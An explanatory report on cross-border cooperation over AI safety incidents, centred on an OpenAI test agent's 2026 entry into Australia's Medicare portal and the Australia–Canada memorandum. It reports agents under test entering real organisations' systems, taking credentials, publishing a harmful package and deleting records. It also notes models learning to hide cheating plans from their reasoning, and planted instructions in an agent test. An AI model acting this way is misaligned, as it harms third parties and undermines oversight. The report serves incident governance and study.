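# International cooperation on AI safety incidents: cross-border investigation, access to evidence, and agreements such as Australia–Canada

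## How an AI system in one country can affect computers in another

In June 2026 an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and read non-public files. OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records in August, and Australia learned of it from an email the company sent on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

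Governments cooperate on AI safety incidents by warning each other, sharing evidence and trying to settle who is responsible for the damage. They need each other because the damage and most of the evidence are in different countries. The *home country*, in this case the United States, is where the AI developer is based and keeps its records. The *affected country*, in this case Australia, is where the computer system that the AI entered or harmed is located. The first agreements date from 2024 and link AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without powers to compel or punish anyone. Australia and Canada followed in March 2026 with a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation.

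### Agents, test runs and products

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the model as usually a language model, which only produces text, and the ordinary program code around it as scaffolding, which gives the model its instructions and reads its output. When the model writes a command, the scaffolding passes it to a tool, and the tool's reply goes back into the model's input. The model then writes its next piece of reasoning and its next command, and this repeats until it finishes or runs out of allotted time. Unless somebody has built in a stop for approval, no person looks at the steps in between. The person who set the task may therefore not know which computers the agent will contact, since the agent picks them as it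 goes.

OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and expected it to answer from published statistics. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

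Nobody outside OpenAI was using the Medicare model. It was experimental, OpenAI did not mean to release it, and it ran without the full set of safeguards that the company puts on its public products. In a training run, a developer gives a model many tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. In an evaluation, the developer also sets the tasks and scores the attempts, but does not change the model. A released product is a finished version with filters and monitoring around it, and customers decide what to ask of it.

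Much of the work on AI incidents considers only systems that have been released. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) discusses monitoring only for systems already in use, and a reporting scheme with the same limit would miss the Medicare run. There can also be too many runs for staff to read through. When OpenAI looked back for problems, its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

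### Four routes across a border

An AI agent that a developer is testing with internet access can enter computers in other countries. The model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, most often in its home country, but the entered system can be anywhere the internet reaches. That system's operator has no contract or account with the developer and no reason to expect the agent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the first to notice the breach, about eight weeks after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

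This route needs a live connection, so a developer can largely close it. OpenAI says it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages. It has also added alarms that go off during a run. Kwon credited these alarms for a warning that reached the New South Wales government within 48 hours in another case, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

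A customer may use an AI agent that was released as a product in another country. The agent carries out the customer's tasks, often on the customer's own computer or in the customer's accounts, while the model may run in a data centre in the home country. If the agent disrupts somebody else's website, a third country may be involved. Who notices depends on what goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who gave an agent access to his computer, which then stopped working, an obvious failure. They also mention a test of Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent in which the testers extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Developers do monitor their products, but automatic monitoring is patchy. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

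**Deliberate misuse** occurs when a person uses an AI system to carry out an attack. The attacker may be in one country, use a model from a second and break into a computer in a third. Kwon raised this possibility in Sydney, and *International AI safety report 2026* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, updated 2026) lists help with cyberattacks among the malicious uses for which evidence is growing. Of the four routes, this is the closest to ordinary computer crime. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reporting outside AI assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and a system operator who is harmed. That assumption fits deliberate misuse well but the Medicare case badly, because an operator was harmed there but, as far as anyone knows, nobody acted maliciously. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the Medicare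 case "a new kind of cyber incident".

The victim of deliberate misuse will probably notice the intrusion first, without knowing that an AI system was involved. The developer may detect the AI system's role, since providers screen their models' inputs and outputs and later review stored records. But if the attacker has downloaded a model and runs it on private machines, the developer sees none of this activity.

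**Harmful code in shared software.** Most programs include packages that other people wrote and placed in public collections. An AI system could put harmful code into such a package, by accident in a test or because an attacker told it to, and the code would then run on every machine that installs the package. The AI system never has to contact those machines, and its run may have ended long before the code does any damage. The first person to notice could be a security researcher, a volunteer who maintains the collection or an operator whose server malfunctions, in any country, and might not see a link to an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident are often scattered among several companies, so no single company sees them all. They leave open how to count harm from one model that spreads across many places. The method of counting matters across borders because ten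 affected countries could each open an investigation and ask the home country for the same records.

### What counts as an AI safety incident

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call something an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm has to be of one of these kinds:

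- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption in the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so, which includes near misses. Under the notes to the definitions, harm can arise during development, before release, and "use" includes misuse. The events covered include malfunctions and interactions between several AI systems, including agents. The OECD's definitions therefore cover all four routes.

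Whether the Medicare entry was an incident or a hazard is harder to say. The portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, Defence Minister Richard Marles said in Cyprus Mail, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Nobody fell ill and no service is known to have stopped. But Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property, and the agency that runs Medicare had to investigate and repair its system. On that reading it was an incident, though someone who requires harm beyond clean-up costs could call it a hazard. A definition based on harm also can't be applied without knowing what the agent did, and in the first weeks the developer may be the only one who knows.

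For that reason, the term *AI safety incident* has a wider meaning from here on: an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or unauthorised entry into a computer system, even if the entry does no harm.

Legislators have mostly defined AI incidents by actual harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, limits a "serious incident" to harm that has already happened. California, OpenAI's home state, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds: access to a model's underlying files that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The published facts of the Medicare case do not seem to fit any of them. According to *Designing escalation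 criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD had already found that regulations and databases disagree over near misses and over whether an incident requires actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) has since offered governments a common report form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, but each country still decides what to do with a report.

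### Where a country's legal power stops

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three different powers. A country may have jurisdiction to make rules about some conduct, to try a case in its courts, or to enforce the law by having its officers search an office, copy a server, arrest a suspect or seize money.

International law gives a country fairly broad freedom to make laws about conduct abroad, and to try people for it, when that conduct has effects at home. The country normally cannot enforce those laws outside its own territory, because only the state that governs a territory may use public force there. Foreign police who took records without that state's consent would violate its sovereignty.

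In the classic *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The case arose after the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people on the Turkish side. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch, and the court held that Turkey had broken no rule by trying him. Turkey was able to put him on trial because he had come ashore. After an AI agent enters a foreign server, the people who ran it and the machines that recorded its actions are still in the home country, so the country where the server is located may not arrest those people or seize those machines there unless some rule permits it.

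Australia's difficulty is therefore mainly in getting evidence from abroad, not a shortage of rules. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said after the breach that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised intrusion into computer systems. But Australian officers cannot copy the agent's records from an American data centre without the agreement of the American government, under a treaty or otherwise, or of the company. The hearing in Sydney also relied partly on goodwill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, declined to appear and that Kwon flew in from the United States in his place.

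### Who holds the evidence

An investigator has to find out what happened on the system the agent entered and why the agent did it. The most useful single record is the agent log, in which the developer records the instructions, reasoning text, commands, replies received and network traffic from an agent's run. The table shows where the main evidence is usually held when an agent under test enters a system abroad.

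| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Which requests arrived, when, and from which network address | Operator of the entered system | Affected country |
| Agent logs | What the agent did, step by step, and its reasoning text | Developer | Home country |
| Task instructions | What the developer asked for, and any limits it set | Developer | Home country |
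| Model version | Which model ran, and with which safeguards | Developer | Home country |
| Cloud-provider records | Which rented machines ran the agent, and their traffic | Cloud company | Home country or a third country |
| Staff messages | When employees learned of the entry and what they decided | Developer | Home country |

The affected country usually holds only the server logs, which can be misleading. For example, OpenAI's agents fetched figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, through other companies' browsing and download services. The institute's logs may well show those companies and not OpenAI.

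Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed for itself on the fifth day after OpenAI's email that its portal had a weakness. For much of the rest, it had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose, and that account changed. In the 10 September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. The 28 September statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as further progress in the review, which an investigator with the agent log could check.

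Agent logs also have limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which the agent's reasoning text contained a plan to cheat. The same research found that when developers penalise a model for such reasoning, the model can learn to leave it out of the text while continuing to misbehave. The text is therefore good evidence of purpose, but not conclusive. The volume of data is also a problem. In October, OpenAI was going through about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, with its own AI models doing much of the reading. A foreign agency that received such an archive whole would struggle to use it.

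Public sources fill little of this gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD's public monitor contains 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but the monitor draws on news articles, and journalists seldom see agent logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request. Without a rule requiring this, each developer decides how long to keep these records.

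The affected country's only evidence, its server logs, may also be deleted before it learns of the incident. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the agent entered the Medicare portal. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 or 60 days would by then have had no record of the entry to compare with OpenAI's account.

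## The Australia–Canada memorandum and the agreements around it, 2024 to July 2026

Australia and Canada had had a memorandum of understanding on AI safety for about three and a half months when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June 2026. Officials wrote it for technical cooperation between AI safety institutes, not with intrusions in mind, and followed a pattern that Britain and the United States had set in 2024.

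### Why the institutes test and do not investigate

Britain launched the first AI safety institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies met to discuss the risks of the most capable models. The UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test emerging types of AI, and named the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners.

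Much of the motive for founding AI safety institutes was surprise at how fast AI was progressing. In the UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the responsible minister compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik and admitted that the speed of progress had been unexpected. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, connects the new British, American and Singaporean bodies with the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course but does not know its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change. Early tests help governments learn about some of these effects sooner. The newsletter also notes that the British institute is not a regulator and does not make policy.

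Testing needs less legal power than investigating. A tester chooses the tasks, runs the model and records what happens, so it needs only the developer's permission or a model that anyone can download. An investigator needs the developer's records of a particular run, so a body that cannot compel the developer to hand them over can investigate only as far as the developer chooses to help.

The first agreements between institutes were about testing too. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding. Donelan told parliament in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), that it would allow an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that each side could use the other's methods and results. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises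 the main elements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists research, safety evaluations, guidance, information-sharing and staff exchanges. The most concrete promise, which Computer Weekly reported, was at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. By choosing a public model, the institutes could avoid showing a foreign government anything a developer had given them in confidence.

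In May 2024 Donelan and the Canadian industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a similar partnership, before Canada had finished setting up its own institute. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries would exchange experts and share computing resources, and the British institute would give the Canadians part of its priority access to a national research computing facility, with a memorandum to follow. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) records that the two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026.

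### The network of institutes and its test of AI agents

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

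Members disagreed about renaming the network. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reported that some members blocked a new name at a meeting in Canada in July 2025. They had dropped their opposition by December.

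After a meeting in San Diego that month, members confirmed a new name and a new mandate centred on measurement, according to *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which includes CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

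The members have run three joint tests. They published the third and largest in July 2025, alongside their meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It was the first to focus on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

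In Singapore's strand, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The agents could call simulated tools that imitated actions such as sending money. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Other tasks were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send somebody's data or money to a third party. The agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless task outright. In the remaining tasks, the risk was easy to overlook. For example, one task asked the agent to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

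Staff of the participating institutes then judged the runs. Model A, a larger, closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller model that anyone can download, passed about 23%. In the previous exercise, in which models only held conversations, the best results were about 99%.

On the tasks with a hidden risk, an agent also failed if it could not work the tools, so these figures do not mean that the agents did harm in more than half of the runs. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so part of the low score comes from trouble using the tools. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and a gap of two percentage points came to about three tasks. They treat the exercise mainly as a lesson in method.

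The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the testers also had two other models judge the test runs. These models disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient. For example, they judged a task harmless even though it required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. OpenAI later used its own models to read much of its archive of agent runs. Those models were newer and the job was different, so the error rates do not carry over, but the result is a good reason for outside investigators to read some of the logs themselves.

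In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on public sets of hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each task. They varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. In 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, they had run into faults in the test machines. Institutes from Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea, with the AI Office, then analysed the transcripts. Of the network's published work, this analysis is the closest to reading an agent's log after an intrusion, and Australian and Canadian staff did it on the same material.

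The work was unevenly shared. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. France and South Korea also ran variations of their own, and Australia ran models in the cybersecurity strand. Kenya moved from annotating results to writing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. Canada translated, annotated and read transcripts, and the published accounts don't show it running models either. A country that only receives another's output depends on that country's choices, as would a country that receives extracts from an agent log.

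In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for outside organisations that evaluate models. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep suitable logs. The Canadian institute added an essay in which it argued that evaluators should publish openly except where details could help an attacker.

### The Australia–Canada text, clause by clause

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) has 15 clauses and appeared online on 5 March 2026. The parties are the Australian department and Canada's Department of Industry, which uses the name Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. No police force, cybersecurity agency or justice ministry is a party. The memorandum's stated purpose (clause 1.1) is to provide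 a framework for "technical cooperation in the field of AI safety".

Clause 2.1 contains the areas that cooperation "may include":

- exchanging information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations (2.1.2, where the published numbering starts);
- coordinating work on international guidelines and standards for evaluating AI (2.1.3);
- joint studies of how to handle synthetic content, such as deepfakes (2.1.4);
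- joint research on measuring and testing AI across its whole life cycle (2.1.5);
- joint research on safeguards and oversight for advanced AI (2.1.6);
- exchanges of staff, including between non-governmental organisations (2.1.7);
- other areas that the departments identify by mutual consent (2.1.8).

The reference to risks in 2.1.2 is the nearest thing to an incident provision. An official could reasonably treat news of an intrusion as information on AI risks and share it with a Canadian colleague, but the clause does not require this and sets no deadline.

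Clause 3 is the only one with deadlines. Within 30 days of the memorandum taking effect, each department was to choose the officials in charge of it and tell the other in writing who they were. Within 180 days, the two were to write a joint workplan. Clause 3.3 allows them to make further "implementing arrangements" for any of the areas of cooperation.

Under clause 5.1, the memorandum does not authorise the departments to share security-classified information. In Australia the lowest classification is "protected", so the exclusion starts at a fairly low level, and a government may well classify a report on a weakness in one of its own systems. Australia and Canada could still share classified material through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, but their AI safety institutes would then depend on the intelligence agencies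 for access to it.

Under Clause 6, each department should keep what it receives confidential and try to give reasonable notice before disclosing anything. The duty does not cover information that is already public or that a department obtained elsewhere. It is also subject to each country's law, so a Canadian official who writes to Canberra about an incident cannot be sure that the letter will stay private. In November 2026, for example, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the Medicare incident after a senator requested them, according to Information Age.

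In clause 7.1 the departments say that they do not intend to share personal information. If a joint activity involves sharing it anyway, each must follow its own privacy law, which may require a separate written agreement. This problem could arise on the first day of an incident, because server logs can contain user names and network addresses, and an agent may have copied files about real people. Under clause 8, the departments coordinate before either publishes general information about their joint activities.

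The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations (clause 12). Neither department funds the other or has to spend anything extra (10). They settle disputes by consultation and may not take them to a court, a tribunal or any third party (11). Either department can end the memorandum with six months' written notice (15), but because it is not binding, the other would have no legal remedy if one left sooner.

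### What is missing, and whether the departments could add it

The text has no provisions on notifying the other country of an incident, investigating incidents, preserving or transferring evidence, liability, or enforcement. It does not contain the word "incident", and "evidence" occurs only once, in clause 6.3.4, which covers how a department can show that it obtained information independently.

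The memorandum's wording would let the departments add an incident arrangement without a new agreement. They could identify incident response as a new area under clause 2.1.8 and then write an implementing arrangement for it under clause 3.3. Clause 5.3 also allows separate arrangements for exchanging information, and clause 14 allows amendment by mutual written consent.

Under such an arrangement, the departments could name officers who answer at weekends and agree on a common form for warnings. They could promise to ask operators of systems that an agent had entered to keep their server logs. If an agent had entered an Australian portal, Australia could send Canada the traces the agent left, so that Canadian operators could search their own systems for it. Staff from both institutes could read any logs that a developer had handed over voluntarily.

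The arrangement could not do much more. It would be as non-binding as the memorandum, and the limits on classified and personal information would still apply unless the departments amended them. Neither department can order a company to produce its records, and "technical cooperation" poorly describes collecting evidence for a prosecution, which governments normally do under treaties. Canada was also not the developer's home country in the Medicare case. If the agent had belonged to Cohere, a developer based in Toronto, a Canadian contact who could telephone the company might have been very useful.

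### Who signed it, and whether work has begun

Published sources differ on who signed the memorandum. In the release *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, the Australian industry minister, Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, say that Charlton signed it at the AI summit in India. The signatories named in the published text are Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the Australian department, and Samir Chhabra, a Canadian director-general acting for Alexandra Dostal, the executive director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

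The memorandum's text is the better evidence of who signed, because it is the document itself and a page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources carries a photograph of Wilson and Chhabra. When Australia made a similar agreement with Britain in May, the department instead showed Charlton and his British counterpart holding the signed copies. Charlton may have signed something ceremonial in India, or the release may have confused two agreements, but no source shows which explanation is right. In a joint statement that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2026) issued on 4 March, during Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Canberra, the leaders welcomed both the AI safety memorandum and a separate three-way memorandum on technology with India, and mentioned that the three countries' AI ministers had met beside the summit in New Delhi.

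The memorandum came into effect on the date of the last signature, which the published text does not give. If the last signature came no later than publication, the contact points were due by 4 April 2026 and the workplan by 1 September, nine days before OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

Neither government appears to have published the contact points or the workplan. They may still exist, because the departments only had to inform each other. The joint workplan in the leaders' statement is a separate one for the partnership with India. Australia may be slow to start. The department had planned to establish its institute in the first half of 2026, but in late May it still described the institute as "currently being established". The institute was also small. AAP's *AI on a budget* put its budget at $29.9 million over four years, compared with about $120 million a year for the British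 institute.

### The memoranda with Britain, Korea and Anthropic

Australia signed two more memoranda within three months, and Canada signed one with South Korea. The table compares all four.

| Memorandum | Date | Who made it | Main areas | Legal force | Incident provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Canada | Published 5 March 2026 | The two industry departments | Information, standards, research, staff exchanges | None (clause 12) | None |
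| Australia–Anthropic | 1 April 2026 | Australian industry minister and Anthropic's chief executive | Technical exchanges on safety, economic data, infrastructure, skills | "Not intended to have legal effect" | None |
| UK–Australia | 25 May 2026 | Ministers, for the two institutes | Information on capabilities and risks, joint research, possible staff exchanges | Not stated in the published overview | None in the overview |
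| Canada–Korea | Announced 8 July 2026 | The two institutes | Information, standards, measurement, safeguards, regular consultations | Not stated in the announcement | None in the announcement |

The British agreement comes closest to covering intrusions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) gives only the agreement's aims, but the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will follow how AI systems could be used in cyberattacks and how they could strengthen defences. The agent entered the Medicare portal less than four weeks after the ministers signed. The institutes had agreed to study what such systems can do in general, which is a different task from investigating what one of them did in a particular incident.

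*Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) describes areas of work that closely resemble those in the Australian text. In the announcement, Myuhng-Joo Kim, who directs the Korean institute, said that it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa". Jhoo (2026), in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*, reports that the standards authorities of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a memorandum in June on shaping international AI standards.

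The agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is the only one of the four with a company as a party, and the only one with a party that keeps agent logs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) includes technical exchanges with the Australian institute and a general commitment by Anthropic to uphold Australian law. Most of the rest concerns growth, including data on how the economy uses AI, energy and data centres, start-ups and training. A ministerial brief that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released likewise begins with encouraging Anthropic's investment, and mentions safety as one of several areas in which to "turn intent into action". Anthropic did not promise to report an intrusion or to keep logs for an Australian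 investigator.

### What a non-binding agreement is good for

The best argument for these memoranda is that governments can make them quickly. Britain and the United States had theirs five months after announcing their institutes. Australia made three between March and May 2026, while it was still setting up its institute. A treaty would normally have gone before parliament first, and governments would have had to agree on definitions of things that were changing during the negotiations.

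They also make it easier for institutes to agree on methods before an incident. In the joint test, annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same run was harmful. For example, they could not always say whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two countries reading the log of a real intrusion would face the same kind of disagreement while a government waited for the answer. Staff exchanges help in a smaller way, because an official who has worked at the other institute knows whom to call.

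Critics object that the agreements are not binding. In AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia*, one critic said Australia should put real money into AI and not rely on a memorandum without legal force. He added that safe models from Anthropic would not be enough if Google's and OpenAI's were unsafe. His second point proved relevant, because the agent in the Medicare portal was OpenAI's. The industry association welcomed the agreement as a step forward for Australia's AI capability.

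The Australia–Canada memorandum's lack of legal force matters less than its choice of parties and subject. A binding version would still have obliged Canada only to do research and exchange staff, and Canada had no records of the Medicare run. The lack of legal force matters more with Anthropic, because a developer can make an enforceable promise to report an intrusion within a fixed time and keep the log, and a government could ask for that promise in a contract.

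The Medicare incident was the first real test of the new connections, and there is little sign that anyone used them. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email, according to the documents that Information Age describes, so for those nine days it had nothing to pass on. In Global News' *Canada watching OpenAI's Australia hack 'closely,' officials say* (2026), a spokesperson for the Canadian department that is a party to the memorandum said the department was aware of the incident and "following developments closely". The statement mentioned a Canadian consultation on AI transparency but not the memorandum. Officials may have been in touch privately, as one would expect from clause 6, but neither government has said so.

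## AI agents under test that entered other organisations' systems, January to July 2026

Before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September 2026, three American developers and a British government institute had admitted that AI agents they were testing had acted against computers or people outside the tests. Google confirmed a similar case. All these agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for such tests to see the most a model can do, and the agents' targets are supposed to be simulated.

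### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They also took credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal services.

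Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published an account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters rejected the material because it contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. A government agency helping a victim read its logs could run into the same filters.

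OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried that its own data might be affected. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared records and identified the cause within a day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

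OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some warning signs could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these missed signals as the main news in the technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced it to the same evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

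The agents also used other people's accounts. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services, two of which the agents only read. The technical report calls one of the services "Organization 1" and does not give its country. It names Modal, an American cloud company, and quotes Modal's confirmation that the agents had not compromised its platform, although they had taken over a program that one of its customers was running there.

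### The cases that ran through Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching the records of 141,006 evaluation runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

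All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did. The effects differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
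- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public collection. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter more of that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning text that the company was real.

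Anthropic has since revised the account in its July post. Its later assessment, published after the end of August, adds that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models because, in their reasoning text, the models treated the real systems as part of a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on that text.

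It changed its view partly because of an experiment that requires the model as well as the log. Staff restarted a model from a chosen point in the recorded run, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its next actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often once the text contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had originally stopped by itself but continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in July's account may have been luck.

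In August, while collecting logs for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered third parties' systems, again in an environment from the same partner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs and reports no further case of similar severity.

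Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of its models had entered a real website during a test. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) attributed this to the same two errors, an open internet connection and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. Meta acknowledged on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the testing partner as Irregular, and reports from an unnamed source that the model changed the company's internal systems. Google, the last of the four, confirmed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test by Irregular, according to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

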